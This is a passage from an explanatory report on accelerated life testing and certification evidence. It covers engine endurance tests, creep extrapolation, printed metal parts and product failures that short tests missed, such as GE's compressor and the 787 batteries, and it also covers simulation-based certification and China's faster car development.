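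| Maximum continuous power | 1 hour 30 minutes |
| At least 15 steps from maximum continuous speed down to idle | 2 hours 30 minutes |
| Six rapid accelerations from idle to takeoff power, each followed by idling | 30 minutes |

During the test, the engine spends a total of almost 19 hours at takeoff power. If a crew uses takeoff power for two minutes per flight, that is as much time at takeoff power as about 560 flights, or nearly a year of service for an average 787. Testers must also hold the gas temperature at its permitted limit during most of the high-power running, which ages the hot parts much faster than normal use.

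The rule also requires 100 starts, 25 of them after the engine has been off for at least two hours. These breaks add 50 hours, so the shortest test takes about 200 hours, or a little over eight days. If an engine cannot reach all its limits at once, the maker may run more than one test. Engineers then take the engine apart and inspect it.

According to the FAA's *Calibration Test, Endurance Test and Teardown Inspection for Turbine Engine Certification* (2006), the endurance test demonstrates a minimum level of durability with the engine at its limits and is not meant to imitate service. Several manufacturers had proposed test cycles closer to real flights, and the FAA decided that some cycles it had accepted in the past strayed too far from the rule. The basic requirements have changed little since 1958.

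Work to replace the 150-hour engine test has taken much longer than the test itself. An FAA advisory committee first accepted a report on an alternative 150-hour test in December 2017 and voted for a revised version in June 2021, according to the Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee's *Engine Harmonization Working Group* (2021).

### Starts, stops and long flights over water

Each flight heats an engine and spins it up, then lets it slow and cool. This repeated stress cracks rotating parts, so 150 hours of mostly steady running is weak evidence about them. The maker therefore has to run another test to decide when airlines should first inspect the engine. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Engine system and component tests* (2012) requires this test either to imitate service, including typical starts and stops, or to follow the rules for engines that will fly far from an airport.

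Some parts are so dangerous when they break that airlines must replace them before that can happen. These life-limited parts include disks, hubs, shafts and high-pressure casings (FAA, 2022). The maker uses analysis, tests or service experience to set an approved life for each part, counted in flights, and airlines must remove the part when it reaches that limit, even if it looks undamaged.

Makers usually test disks in a spin pit, a chamber with the air pumped out, where a motor repeatedly takes the disk to full speed and back. At one cycle per minute, with each cycle standing for a flight, 20,000 cycles take 14 days. An aircraft making 600 flights a year would take 33 years to fly that many. But a disk in an engine also spends hours hot and under load on every flight, and quick cycles leave out most of the damage this causes. Engineers account for that damage by testing the material separately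 and, where it matters, holding the disk at speed for longer.

A twin-engine airliner that loses an engine over an ocean may have to fly for hours on the other. Airlines call permission for such routes ETOPS, and under US rules a maker can get it in two main ways. The first is for the aircraft and engine combination to accumulate 250,000 engine-hours in service, which 25 twin-engine aircraft flying ten hours a day would reach in about 16 months. The second is to seek approval for the first day of service, which requires a much longer engine test than the basic one. Under section 33.201, the engine must complete at least 3,000 simulated flights with its rotors deliberately unbalanced, plus three diversions at maximum continuous power, each as long as the longest diversion the maker wants approved.

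If each simulated flight takes 15 minutes, 3,000 of them take 31 days of running, so using a test stand saves more than a year compared with waiting for the fleet to fly them. But a test stand can miss faults that appear only in real weather or under real maintenance, which is why the rules count service experience.

The Code of Federal Regulations also requires an aircraft with a new type of turbine engine to fly for at least 300 hours before certification, and other aircraft for at least 150. Each production engine then goes through a burn-in that includes at least five hours at maximum continuous power.

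### How long will hot metal last?

Hot metal under a steady load creeps, slowly stretching until it breaks. A turbine blade can fail this way at a stress it would carry indefinitely when cold. Engineers measure creep by hanging a weight on a hot specimen and waiting, and they shorten the test by making the specimen hotter.

F. R. Larson and James Miller of General Electric published the usual method for converting the results in 1952. It follows from the Arrhenius formula, which gives the time for the metal to build up the damage *D* that breaks it:

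t = (D/γ) exp(Ea / kT)

Taking logarithms to base 10 and multiplying by T gives:

T × (C + log t) = Ea / (2.303 k)

Here C is −log(D/γ), T is in kelvin and t is in hours. At a given stress, the right-hand side is a constant, now called the Larson-Miller parameter. For many steels and nickel alloys, C is about 20. Engineers test specimens at several stresses and temperatures, plot stress against the parameter, and read off how much stress the metal can carry for the life they need.

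Suppose a part must carry a certain stress for 100,000 hours (11.4 years) at 600 °C (873.15 K). With C at 20, the parameter is 873.15 × (20 + 5), or about 21,830. For a specimen under the same stress at 700 °C (973.15 K), log t = 21,830 / 973.15 − 20 = 2.43, so it should last about 270 hours, or 11 days. At 650 °C it should last about 4,430 hours, or six months.

The extra 100 °C shortens the test by a factor of 370, so a small error in C causes a large error in the calculated life. The table shows the life at 600 °C that engineers would calculate from each test with other values of C.

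| Value of C | From 270 hours at 700 °C | From 4,430 hours at 650 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 59,000 hours | 77,000 hours |
| 20 | 100,000 hours | 100,000 hours |
| 22 | 169,000 hours | 130,000 hours |

The six-month test gives a narrower range because its conditions are closer to those of use. Engineers can also estimate C from their own results at several temperatures, but they again have to wait for the cooler specimens to break.

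A common rule limits extrapolation to three times the length of the longest test. To support a prediction for 100,000 hours, a maker would need results from a test of about 33,000 hours, or almost four years. A jet-engine part that has to last 20,000 hours would need about nine months of testing.

The limit exists because metals change while they are hot. In some high-chromium steels for power stations, new particles form after tens of thousands of hours and use up the particles that made the steel strong. Short tests at higher temperatures overestimated the load these steels could carry over a long life. The test temperature must also stay below the point at which the alloy's structure changes, much as a chip must be tested below the temperature at which its plastic casing softens.

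### Printed metal parts

A 3D printer can produce a redesigned metal part in days. In the most common method for aircraft parts, a laser melts metal powder in thin layers, one on top of another. The maker needs no new mould or forging die, so manufacturing no longer takes up most of the redesign time, and qualification takes up a larger share.

Printing makes that qualification harder because the printer creates the material along with the part. The part's strength depends on the powder, the laser's power and path, the direction of the layers and the heat treatment afterwards. It also depends on the part's shape, because a thin wall cools differently from a thick block. Small pores or rough surfaces can start fatigue cracks. Ng and Tomblin write that the properties of ordinary metals depend less on the process than those of composites do, and that engineers understand the important metal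 processes well. Printed metal is closer to a composite in this respect, so handbook values for the same alloy when forged do not apply to it.

Shared data can help with printed materials. *Markforged X7 System and Onyx FR-A w/ Carbon Fiber FR-A Material Qualification* (Chavez-Salas, 2023) gives allowables for a plastic reinforced with carbon fibre and made on a particular printer. A company with a different printer would have to show that its parts match, and the same reasoning applies to printed metal.

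NASA takes this approach in its 2021 standard for printed spaceflight parts, NASA-STD-6030. A maker first qualifies the combination of powder, machine and settings, then develops and freezes the process for a specific part. Technicians print test specimens alongside the parts and check that the specimens' strength stays within the expected range. If the maker later changes the frozen process, it must show again that the parts are acceptable.

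Testing time depends on how the part can fail. Running thirty fatigue specimens to ten million cycles each, at 50 cycles a second, would take ten weeks on one machine or one week on ten, so a maker can avoid most of that delay by using more machines. More machines don't shorten creep testing in the same way. Printed alloys often have finer grains than cast ones, which can make them creep faster, so a maker cannot assume that the old creep data still apply. If a hot engine part must last 20,000 hours, the factor-of-three rule would require about nine months of testing for a new printing process, even though the printer could make the part in a few days.

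A change of shape alone may need far less testing. If the new part's wall thicknesses and temperatures fall within the range the maker has already tested, its allowables still apply, and the maker only has to cut up a first example, check it for defects and test the finished part. Makers therefore gain most by qualifying a wide range of shapes at the start.

### Spacecraft without a crew

A regulator decides whether an airliner has passed. US launch rules for satellites protect people on the ground and other spacecraft but do not require the satellite to last, so its owner decides how much evidence is enough. NASA sorts its uncrewed missions into four risk classes, from A for the most important to D for those where failure is most acceptable.

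Owners often build only one spacecraft, so they may have no spare copy to test to destruction. Engineers can instead test the unit that will fly, a practice called protoflight testing. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center vibrates a dedicated test copy at twice the expected power for two minutes in each direction. It vibrates a unit that will fly at the same level for only one minute in each direction, to avoid using up too much of its fatigue life.

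The test loads are also smaller. NASA's structural standard requires engineers to load a metal structure to 1.4 times its highest expected load if it is a dedicated test copy, but to only 1.2 times if it will fly. Boeing loaded the 787 to 1.5 times its highest expected load. A structure tested to only 1.2 times may have less strength in reserve, and engineers partly make up for this by designing it with a larger margin against permanent bending.

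An airliner's structure has to survive tens of thousands of flights, but a satellite's structure meets its heaviest loads during a few minutes of launch. Vibration tests lasting minutes can therefore cover most of the satellite structure's fatigue life, and the satellite's owner can approve a redesigned bracket in days once the material is familiar. Parts that move or wear in orbit, such as the bearings in the wheels that turn a satellite, still need long life tests because nobody can replace them.

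## When have short tests missed failures that came later?

An accelerated test predicts service life only if parts fail in the test the same way they will fail in service. Meeker and Escobar (1998) warned in *Pitfalls of accelerated testing* that extrapolating from test conditions to normal use raises serious concerns. Sometimes a part passes the test but fails years later, and sometimes engineers spend money on a fault that would never have occurred in service.

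### How one failure can hide another

Suppose an electrical part can fail in two ways. Its contacts may oxidise, with an activation energy of 0.8 eV, or its adhesive may decay, with an activation energy of 0.4 eV. At 120 °C, the contacts of a typical part fail after 1,000 hours, and the adhesive would fail after 4,000. The Arrhenius formula then gives the time to each failure at other temperatures.

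| Temperature | Life before oxidation | Life before adhesive decay | What fails first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 °C | 1,000 hours | 4,000 hours | Contacts |
| 100 °C | 3,500 hours | 7,500 hours | Contacts |
| 80 °C | 14,500 hours | 15,200 hours | Either |
| 50 °C (normal use) | 167,000 hours (19 years) | 52,000 hours (5.9 years) | Adhesive |

Each mechanism gives a straight line on a plot of the logarithm of life against 1/T. The line for oxidation is twice as steep because oxidation has twice the activation energy. The lines cross at about 79 °C, where both mechanisms give a life of 16,000 hours. Above that temperature the contacts usually fail first, and below it the adhesive does.

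In ovens at 100 °C and 120 °C, oxidation breaks nearly every part before its adhesive can fail. The engineer sees only one kind of failure and predicts a life of 19 years at 50 °C, but the adhesive lasts about six. Engineers call this a masked failure mode. Checking whether the data points stray from a straight line does not reveal it, because the line bends only below the test temperatures. A test at 80 °C would reveal it, since the adhesive would fail first in about half the parts, but the test would take about 20 months.

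Engineers can find the problem sooner, but only if they already suspect the adhesive. They can test the adhesive by itself, which takes 4,000 hours, or five and a half months, at 120 °C. They can also remove some parts from the oven at intervals and measure how strongly the adhesive still holds.

The error is smaller but harder to spot when both processes weaken the same joint, like the parallel reactions that Escobar and Meeker describe. If the two kinds of damage in the example add up, a joint lasts 800 hours at 120 °C and about 2,400 hours at 100 °C. Those results give an activation energy of 0.70 eV and a predicted life of 7.9 years at 50 °C, but the true life is 4.5 years. A third oven at 80 °C would give 0.64 eV for the range from 80 °C to 100 °C. An engineer could easily take this drop of 0.06 eV for noise, because a 20% error in the ratio of two lifetimes can change the estimate by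 about twice as much.

Testing lithium-ion batteries only at high temperatures misses the damage that charging in the cold can cause. Heat speeds up the side reactions that age a cell, but cold charging can deposit metallic lithium, which also reduces the cell's capacity.

Masking can also mislead a maker that compares a redesigned part with the old one in the same oven. Suppose the old part fails only by oxidation. The new one has better contacts but a cheaper adhesive, and fails only by adhesive decay. Given the lifetimes in the table, the new part lasts four times as long as the old one at 120 °C but less than a third as long at 50 °C.

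### Failures that only the test can cause

The opposite mistake is to fix a fault that would never have appeared in service. Escobar and Meeker cite the statistician Wayne Nelson's example of engineers who made a costly effort to remove a failure that only high stress could cause.

A wrong activation energy can lead to the same waste. For a failure in the metal layers of an electronic device, with an activation energy of 1.2 eV, Escobar and Meeker give an acceleration factor of 491 between a test at 160 °C and use at 90 °C. A failure that appears after 500 hours of testing should therefore take about 28 years to appear in use, and most makers could ignore it. An engineer who assumed the chip industry's usual 0.7 eV would calculate a factor of only 37 and expect failures after about two years. The maker would then redesign a sound part and wait for it to pass the tests again.

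Engineers can usually tell the two cases apart by examining the broken unit and asking whether the same damage could build up in normal use. This is easiest for familiar materials. A maker using a new alloy or adhesive may not know whether it could, and the cautious choice is then to fix the fault anyway, even though this adds time, weight or expense.

The question of missed failures comes up most often after highly accelerated life testing (HALT), which deliberately breaks prototypes. Some engineers have also used such tests to claim a reliability figure. Sandia National Laboratories' *A Statistical Perspective on Highly Accelerated Testing* (2015) describes the extreme version, in which a handful of units, often built before full production, survive a single very high stress. The claim depends on knowing how stress affects the chance of failure. Suppose 22 units survive 100 hours at twice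 the normal load, and life is inversely proportional to some power of the load. If the exponent is 5, the test is equivalent to 3,200 hours of normal use. If it is 9, the test is equivalent to 51,200 hours. The exponent cannot be determined from a test at only one load.

### Idle hours, whole machines and combined stresses

In *More pitfalls of accelerated tests* (2013), Meeker, Sarakakis and Gerokostopoulos list several mistakes, including predicting life from HALT and dividing test units equally among the stress levels. Few units fail at the mildest level, so engineers need to test more units there. In Escobar and Meeker's test of an electronic device meant for 10 °C, 100 of the 165 units were at 40 °C, and 10 of them failed. An equal split among the four temperatures would have put about 41 units at 40 °C, where only four would have been expected to fail.

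Another mistake is to ignore the damage that occurs while equipment stands idle. A washing-machine bearing can go through 12 years of washing in a 10-month test, but rust has only those 10 months to form. A rubber seal that perishes after eight years in damp air would still look sound at the end of the test.

Meeker and colleagues also advise against accelerated life tests on whole systems. If a machine contains one component that ages with an activation energy of 0.4 eV and another with 0.8 eV, running it at 120 °C instead of 50 °C ages the first 13 times as fast and the second 167 times as fast. By the time the first component has aged the equivalent of ten years, the second will have aged about 129 years, and it will probably have failed long before then.

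Stresses can also interact. Engineers often multiply the acceleration factors for heat and voltage, which is correct only if the effect of each does not depend on the other. Some failures occur only under two stresses at once. Electronic Design's *Wrong Method* describes a valve that failed only under random vibration at temperatures between −20 °C and −30 °C. Neither a vibration test at room temperature nor a cold test without vibration would have found this fault, however long it ran.

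### General Electric's refrigerator compressor

In the early 1980s General Electric's refrigerators used reciprocating compressors, in which a piston moves back and forth. Rotary compressors, already common in air conditioners, wasted less energy, and GE decided to make its own. Wise (2024) describes the failure that followed in *The Old GE, 1886-1986*. A designer adapting an air-conditioning compressor found a way to make a key part from a cheaper metal. Managers wanted the product out quickly, and GE rushed the reliability tests. Customers had about a million of these refrigerators by 1989, when the cheaper part began to fail. Replacing them cost GE hundreds of millions of dollars, or at least $200 each.

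The design was new in several ways. Priest and Sanchez, who describe what appears to be the same project without naming the company, write that no one had used a rotary compressor in a refrigerator before, and that the design needed powdered-metal parts, which the company had never made. According to Magaziner and Patinkin's article *Cold Competition* (1989), no product had ever been mass-produced to such extreme tolerances. The article presented the compressor as an example of how investment could keep jobs in the United States. It appeared in the year to which Wise dates the failures.

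GE had little experience from which to work out an acceleration factor for the new part. If a refrigerator's compressor runs 40% of the time, running it nonstop speeds up the test by a factor of 2.5, so simulating ten years of service takes four years. To finish in two months, engineers would need another factor of 24 from extra heat and pressure, and nobody could say whether those conditions would speed up the test that much for a new metal in a new machine.

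A longer test would probably have caught this fault. GE launched the compressor in 1986, and the parts began to fail within about three years. If wear depends on running hours, about 14 months of nonstop running at normal load would have caused the same wear. Frequent starts can also wear a bearing, because the oil film is thinnest at low speed, so a good test would have switched some compressors on and off. Waiting 14 months would have been expensive, but a million refrigerators in three years is about 28,000 a month, and each month before the first failures added that many to the eventual bill.

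### The Boeing 787's batteries

Lithium-ion batteries failed in two Boeing 787s within ten days in January 2013. One caught fire in an aircraft parked at Boston, and the other forced an emergency landing in Japan. Regulators grounded the fleet, then 50 aircraft, for more than three months.

During certification, Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours when the second battery failed. If the estimate had been right, the chance of two such failures in that time would have been about one in 20,000.

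The estimate relied partly on a development test in which engineers forced one of the battery's eight cells to short-circuit. The damage did not spread to the other cells in the test, but it did in the Boston fire. Japan's transport safety investigators concluded that the test had not properly reproduced how the battery was installed in the aircraft, and so had underestimated the effects of a short circuit. American investigators also blamed Boeing's design requirements and the FAA's review. Neither group established for certain what had started the short circuits.

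Repeating the short-circuit test on a battery wired and mounted as in the aircraft, which takes days, might have corrected the error about whether a cell failure would spread. Ageing the batteries for longer would not have. Testing more batteries could have exposed the other error, about how often cells fail. Each 787 carries two of these batteries, so the fleet had two failures in fewer than 200,000 battery-hours of flight. At that rate, 100 batteries running for 96 days would have had at least two failures on average, if the test rig reproduced whatever caused the failures in flight.

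Boeing added insulation between the cells and put the battery in a steel box that vents outside the aircraft, so approval depended less on predicting how often a cell would fail. When a cell failed in another 787 in January 2014, the damage did not spread to the rest of the battery.

### Solar panels that cracked

A plastic sheet on the back of a solar panel keeps water out and insulates the electrical parts. In the early 2010s some makers used sheets of polyamide, a kind of nylon. Panels with these sheets passed the standard international tests, which include 1,000 hours at 85 °C and 85% humidity, 200 temperature cycles and a dose of ultraviolet light, but many of the sheets cracked after several years outdoors. Some owners had to repair or replace their panels long before the end of the output guarantee, which is commonly about 25 years.

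The tests do not combine these stresses as the outdoors does. A panel spends its 1,000 hours in the humidity chamber in the dark, and the ultraviolet dose in the tests is roughly what the front of a panel receives in a few months of sunshine. On a roof, the sheet is exposed to light, heat and moisture at the same time, while wind and temperature changes repeatedly bend and stretch it. Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory later reproduced the cracks in a chamber that applied several of these stresses together.

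So more hours in the dark humidity chamber probably would not have revealed the fault. A combined test could have, but its designers already knew which failure they wanted to reproduce. For a new plastic with no field record, they would have had to guess which combination of stresses mattered.

### Intel's desktop processors

Some of Intel's fastest 13th- and 14th-generation desktop processors, launched in 2022 and 2023, became unstable after months of use. Owners reported crashes, often while running games. In 2024 Intel traced the fault to a circuit that distributes timing signals within the processor's cores, which aged too quickly at high voltage and temperature. The processor's own control code contributed by sometimes setting the voltage too high. Intel issued corrected code, which could not repair processors that had already aged, and extended the warranty from three years to five.

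An operating-life test normally holds a chip at its highest rated voltage, so it covers this kind of ageing only if chips stay within the rating in customers' computers. In the Microchip product family whose ageing speeds up by a factor of 2.72 for every extra 0.1 volts, running 0.2 volts above the rating would shorten ten years of life to about 16 months. Intel's circuits may be more or less sensitive to voltage.

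Testing for another 1,000 hours at the rated voltage would not have shown that the control code was requesting too much voltage. Engineers could have found this by recording the voltage that finished computers supplied to the chips during ordinary use, including light work and idling, and then testing chips at the highest voltages recorded. The recording might take days, and the life test would still take weeks.

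### How often do short tests get it right?

These four cases are well known because the tests failed. When a test catches a bad bearing or a weak adhesive, the part stays in the laboratory and few people hear about it. Suppose 50 redesigns have a serious ageing fault and the tests catch 45 of them. The public learns only of the other five, and would see the same five failures if only five redesigns had been faulty and the tests had caught none.

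Reported cases can also understate how often short tests miss later failures. A part that wears out in eight years instead of the promised twelve may never make the news, because the warranty has expired and each owner assumes bad luck.

Comparing predictions with performance in service for an ordinary group of products would be better, but few such comparisons have been published. The National Research Council's study of military equipment discusses a US Army trial from 1987 that comes close. Suppliers of a radio had predicted its reliability from a handbook of component failure rates. Most of the radios failed more often than predicted, some more than ten times as often, and at least one did better than its prediction. The trial is evidence against adding up failure rates from a handbook, but it provides little evidence about life tests on real units.

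A single product can show whether a test produces the right kind of failure. A valve in a newly designed reciprocating refrigerator compressor broke in customers' homes, and an accelerated test then broke the same valve in the same way. Engineers could use that test with some confidence on the redesigned valve. But they already knew about the failure, so the result does not show how often a test finds an unknown fault.

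The fibre-positioning robots of the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument are a fairer example, because the life tests came first. Tests on 78 robots did not reveal a type of motor failure that appeared after installation. Chance could partly explain this. If a fault affects 2% of robots, a sample of 78 will contain no affected robots about 21% of the time, but the fault would disable about 100 of the instrument's 5,000 robots. In that case, testing more robots would have helped more than testing the same ones for longer. Neither would have helped if the fault came from conditions at the telescope that were absent from the laboratory.

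Even a maker with good records has trouble checking its own predictions. Customers return only some of the units that fail, and the maker seldom knows how many hours each one ran or how hot it was. Most qualification tests also establish only an upper limit on the failure rate, not a forecast the maker could check. Checking a prediction of ten years' life takes ten years, and by then the maker has usually changed the design.

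## Can simulation replace physical tests?

A computer can simulate ten years of loads on a part in minutes, but the calculation has to include how fast the material ages, which engineers learn by ageing samples of it. Simulation therefore replaces much of the testing when a maker reshapes a part in a familiar material, but far less when the material is new.

### Calculating how long a part will last

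To predict where a metal bracket with a bolt hole will crack in a machine that shakes it every day, engineers begin with the loads. Sensors on machines in use, or a simulation of the whole machine, might show 1,000 light loads a day, 100 medium ones and 5 heavy ones. Engineers then calculate the stress throughout the bracket by finite element analysis, which divides the part into thousands of small blocks and solves for the forces between them. They can calculate temperatures the same way. The stress is highest at the edge of the hole, so a crack should start there.

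The next step needs a damage law, a formula for how quickly the material deteriorates under a given stress. For fatigue in many metals, a power law fits well:

N = N₀ × (S₀ / S)^m

Here N is the number of cycles that the metal survives at stress S, N₀ is the number it survives at a reference stress S₀, and m measures how steeply life falls as stress rises. Suppose coupons of the metal last 78,000 cycles at 250 MPa, and m is 5. Engineers usually apply Miner's rule, which assumes that each load cycle uses up 1/N of the part's life and that the part fails when these fractions add up to 1.

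| Stress at the hole | Loads per day | Cycles to failure | Share of life used per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MPa | 1,000 | 7.6 million | 0.0131% |
| 150 MPa | 100 | 1.0 million | 0.0100% |
| 250 MPa | 5 | 78,000 | 0.0064% |

The bracket loses 0.0295% of its life a day, so it should last about 3,390 days, or 9.3 years. If owners put ten heavy loads a day on it instead of five, it should last 7.6 years.

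Each step mixes calculation with measurement.

| Step | What the computer supplies | What someone has to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Loads | Forces on each part of the machine | How people actually use the machine |
| Local stress and temperature | Stress and heat at every point | Stiffness, expansion and heat flow in the material, and stresses left over from manufacture |
| Damage law | A curve through the test results | The life of coupons made of the actual material by the actual process |
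| Accumulated damage | The daily total | Whether damage from mixed loads really adds up |
| Predicted life | The day the total reaches 1 | How much one part differs from the next |

The damage law usually takes the longest to establish. If engineers had tested coupons only at 250 MPa and borrowed m from similar metals, a value of 4 would predict a life of 4.9 years for the bracket and a value of 6 would predict 15.5. They can measure m by testing at 100 MPa as well. At 50 cycles a second, a coupon reaches 7.6 million cycles in about 42 hours, so the law for fatigue takes days or weeks to measure. Creep and corrosion depend on time as well as load, and their laws can take months or years to measure.

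Miner's rule is also an approximation, because it ignores the order of the loads. One heavy load can start a crack that later light loads extend, or it can squeeze the metal around an existing crack and slow its growth. In experiments with mixed loads, the rule's damage total at failure has ranged from well under 1 to more than 2.

### What the calculation leaves out

Engineers already trust simulation for loads and stresses in familiar structures, and for designs that lie between ones they have tested. If brackets 4 mm and 6 mm thick both lasted as long as the model predicted, a maker can reasonably skip the life test on a 5 mm bracket. A 2 mm bracket still needs a test because it might buckle, which the thicker ones would not have done.

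A model normally describes the part as designed. A real bracket may have a scratch at the edge of the hole, and if the scratch raises the stress there by 20%, the predicted life falls from 9.3 years to 3.7. Engineers can add scratches to the model, but they have to inspect finished parts to learn how deep and how common the scratches are. For some processes, they also cannot measure the material's final properties in advance. EASA's *CS 25.601 General*, guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator, notes that casting, bonding and 3D printing settle these properties only near the end of making the part.

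A program that calculates only fatigue will not predict rust. Someone has to think of each failure mechanism and supply its damage law. The makers of nylon-backed solar panels, for example, did not foresee the cracking that the standard tests also missed.

A Chinese case shows how simulation can be used to replace the part of a test that matters most. China Daily's *'Fast-track' NEVs face tighter grip over safety flaws* (2026) describes an electric carmaker that ran 2,000 of 10,000 door-handle tests physically and simulated the rest. If each test was one opening of the same handle, the physical test stopped at a fifth of the required life. Under the Weibull rule for trading units against time, with a β of 3, the maker would have needed 125 times as many handles to show the same reliability as a full-length test. The simulation could replace the missing openings only if it included a measured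 law for how the latch and hinge wear. At one opening every ten seconds, doing those 8,000 openings physically would have taken about 22 hours at room temperature, though longer in heat and ice.

### What aviation regulators accept

Aircraft makers call the use of calculations in place of some tests certification by analysis. US rules already allow it for strength, but a maker must test its structure unless it has shown that its analysis is reliable (FAA, *Proof of Structure*, 2014). EASA has a similar policy. In a presentation, EASA (2026) explained that an applicant proposes how to show that it meets each rule, and EASA accepts or rejects the proposal. How far EASA relies on an analysis depends on its accuracy and on how closely the structure resembles ones that makers have already tested.

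A maker with a wholly new kind of structure still load-tests a full-size example. If the structure resembles one the maker has already tested, a few more tests may be enough. For a near copy, the maker can use analysis to apply the earlier physical test results to the new design, without new tests.

EASA proposed more detailed guidance in its 55-page draft *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), which lists 17 rules for large aeroplanes, including those on bird strikes, crash landings and fatigue. For composites, EASA's *Reliability of Composite Analysis* acknowledges that certification still relies heavily on physical tests to validate the analysis, and that development has become much slower and more expensive. Its subtitle distinguishes calibration, which means adjusting a model until it matches known results, from the validation domain, the range of conditions in which engineers have checked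 the model's predictions. A model can match its calibration data perfectly and still be wrong outside its validation domain.

Flight behaviour is easier to simulate than ageing, because a test flight can check a prediction within hours. AIAA (2021), a professional society for aerospace engineers, recommends six tasks for applicants that want to use models to reduce flight testing. The recommendations cover performance, handling, static loads and aeroelastic stability (resistance to dangerous vibrations such as flutter), but not fatigue or corrosion.

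Mauery and colleagues' *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (2021) sets out a 20-year vision with a goal of about 2040. It was written for NASA, which does not certify airliners. Certification by analysis was still mostly a prospect in June 2026, when Markus Fischer of the German aerospace centre DLR said that it might partly replace expensive tests and help new technology mature sooner, according to Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026).

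That same month, the FAA proposed modernising its certification rules for airliners and their engines. In *BWB and AI*, an article about an aircraft being designed with the help of artificial intelligence, the aviation consultancy JDA Solutions finds no FAA rule or guidance for judging such designs. JDA expects the FAA to hold them to the existing safety requirements, so designing aircraft faster would not by itself reduce the evidence each design needs.

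### Judging a model's credibility

Regulators need a way to decide when a model is good enough, and in 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published a standard for this, V&V 40. ASME wrote it for medical devices, but the method would also suit the bracket.

The maker first states the question, such as whether a new bracket will last ten years, and what part the model will play in answering it. The maker then assesses the risk of using the model, which depends on how much the decision relies on the model and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A model that helps engineers choose which brackets to test carries little risk, because the test would expose a mistake. If the model replaces the test and a broken bracket could injure someone, the risk is high, and the maker has to set a stricter standard for the evidence supporting the model.

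There are three kinds of evidence for trusting a simulation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, for example by halving the size of the blocks and seeing whether the stress changes. Validation compares the model's predictions with physical experiments. Applicability is how closely those experiments match the conditions the model is being used for. Fatigue tests at room temperature may validate the model well but have little bearing on a bracket beside a hot engine.

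The *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) propose a similar process for helicopter flight models, which includes judging a model's influence, predictability and credibility. The process starts from the individual certification rules, so a model may be good enough for one rule and not for another.

For ageing, applicability is usually the hardest requirement. Comparing a model with 1,000-hour tests shows that it works for 1,000 hours, but is much weaker evidence that it works for 50,000. The standard lets a maker argue that the model works for the longer period if the maker can show that the same ageing mechanism will still be operating.

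### How carmakers shortened development

Chinese carmakers have gone further than most in replacing tests with simulation. They develop a new model in about two years, compared with three to five at established foreign companies, according to NDTV's *China Is Developing Cars So Quickly That Regulators Fear Safety Risks*. The car designer IAT and China's carmakers' association estimate that artificial intelligence could cut this to 18 months. Gasgoo's *Building a Car in 12 Months?* (2026) reports that some companies have tried to do it in 12.

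Some of Chinese carmakers' speed comes from simulation. According to McKinsey's *Automotive product development*, they do 65% of their testing with software and virtual prototypes, compared with 40% to 50% for carmakers elsewhere. If the total amount of testing is the same, Chinese carmakers do about 30% to 40% less physical testing. McKinsey estimates that full use of virtual testing could halve the number of prototypes.

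LightSource's *China Time*, a software vendor's article, lists McKinsey's estimates for testing and other changes.

| Change | Months saved |
|---|---|
| More simulated and automated testing | 9–11 |
| Developing software separately from hardware | 3–10 |
| Making batteries and motors in-house | 3–4 |
| Cheaper moulds, and starting on tools before the design is final | 1–4 |
| Fewer versions and more shared parts | 1–3 |

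If these savings can be added together, testing accounts for between a third and a half of the total. McKinsey's figure of nine to eleven months for testing also includes automation, which speeds up physical tests as well as virtual ones, so simulation alone probably saves less. AutoTechInsight's *The real meaning of China Speed* reports that suppliers attribute much of the saving to coordination. Some foreign companies have managed similar times in China. Renault developed an electric Twingo there in 21 months, and Volkswagen developed an electric SUV in 24 months, using artificial intelligence and virtual reality to check the design digitally.

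Reusing parts also makes simulation more reliable. Farm Equipment's *Another global manufacturing earthquake is brewing in China* describes how the carmaker Zeekr uses artificial intelligence to search a 20-year-old digital library for existing parts that could suit a new car. A part that has spent years on the road has ageing data, so the engineers mostly have to check that its loads in the new car are no worse than in the old one.

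### What happened to quality?

Owner surveys do not show that Chinese cars have become much worse. J.D. Power's *Chinese Domestic Brands Prevail in Initial Quality Study for the First Time* (2026) found 218 problems per 100 new vehicles for Chinese brands, against 224 for international mass-market brands and 219 for premium ones. J.D. Power's *New-Energy Vehicle Quality Problems in China Stall, But Nearly 70% Are Design-Related* (2026) reported that the average for new-energy vehicles, which are mostly battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids, rose by 5 to 231. Li (2026) reported in *Design issues dominate as China NEV quality growth slows, J.D. Power finds* that defects and malfunctions did not increase. Most of the complaints were about design and ease of use, which no life test would have caught.

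These surveys cover new cars, so they would miss parts that wear out after eight years. J.D. Power's dependability study covers older cars, and its latest edition found 192 problems per 100 vehicles, about 5 fewer than the year before and the first fall since 2022 (J.D. Power, 2026). But the 2025 edition surveyed people who had bought their cars between February 2021 and June 2024, so none of the cars was much more than four years old. Li (2025), in *R&D pressures, cost-cutting affect car quality, finds J.D. Power*, presents that edition as evidence about petrol cars, but other types of car have been developed faster.

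Batteries in some of GAC Aion's electric models reportedly failed after 150,000 kilometres, and the company is repairing or replacing them for free. Owners of one brand reported leaking air suspension during a heatwave above 40 °C in Chongqing. Zhu Xichan, an automotive engineering professor at Tongji University, told China Daily that complaints of rust in quickly developed cars often stem from skipped humidity and corrosion tests. These reports describe individual cases and do not show how common the faults are or whether slower development would have prevented them.

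In January 2026, without waiting for better data, China's industry ministry made reliability tests mandatory for new models, citing the risks of shortened development, according to Caixin's *China Sets Stricter Entry Rules to Rein In Rushed Car Launches* (2026). Regulators then moved to raise the road test for new-energy vehicles from 15,000 to 30,000 kilometres, the distance required for petrol cars. The shorter test had been a temporary concession to a young industry, as Cao (2026) explains in *Tougher road tests to raise NEV quality control*.

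On 10 October the ministry and three other agencies published a draft that adds at least a year of environmental testing, covering two winters and a summer. Carmakers could no longer accept suppliers' test reports without checking them and would have to keep test records for at least six years, according to Gasgoo's *China to Tighten Vehicle Approval Rules* (2026). From 1 January 2027, makers would have to submit the evidence when they apply for approval. *China drafts new rules for cars* (2026) reports that makers of models already on sale with innovative designs would have until 1 July 2027 to submit it. After that, they would have to stop production and recall any model that had safety hazards and no evidence on file. The draft is open for public comment until 10 November, so the rules may change.

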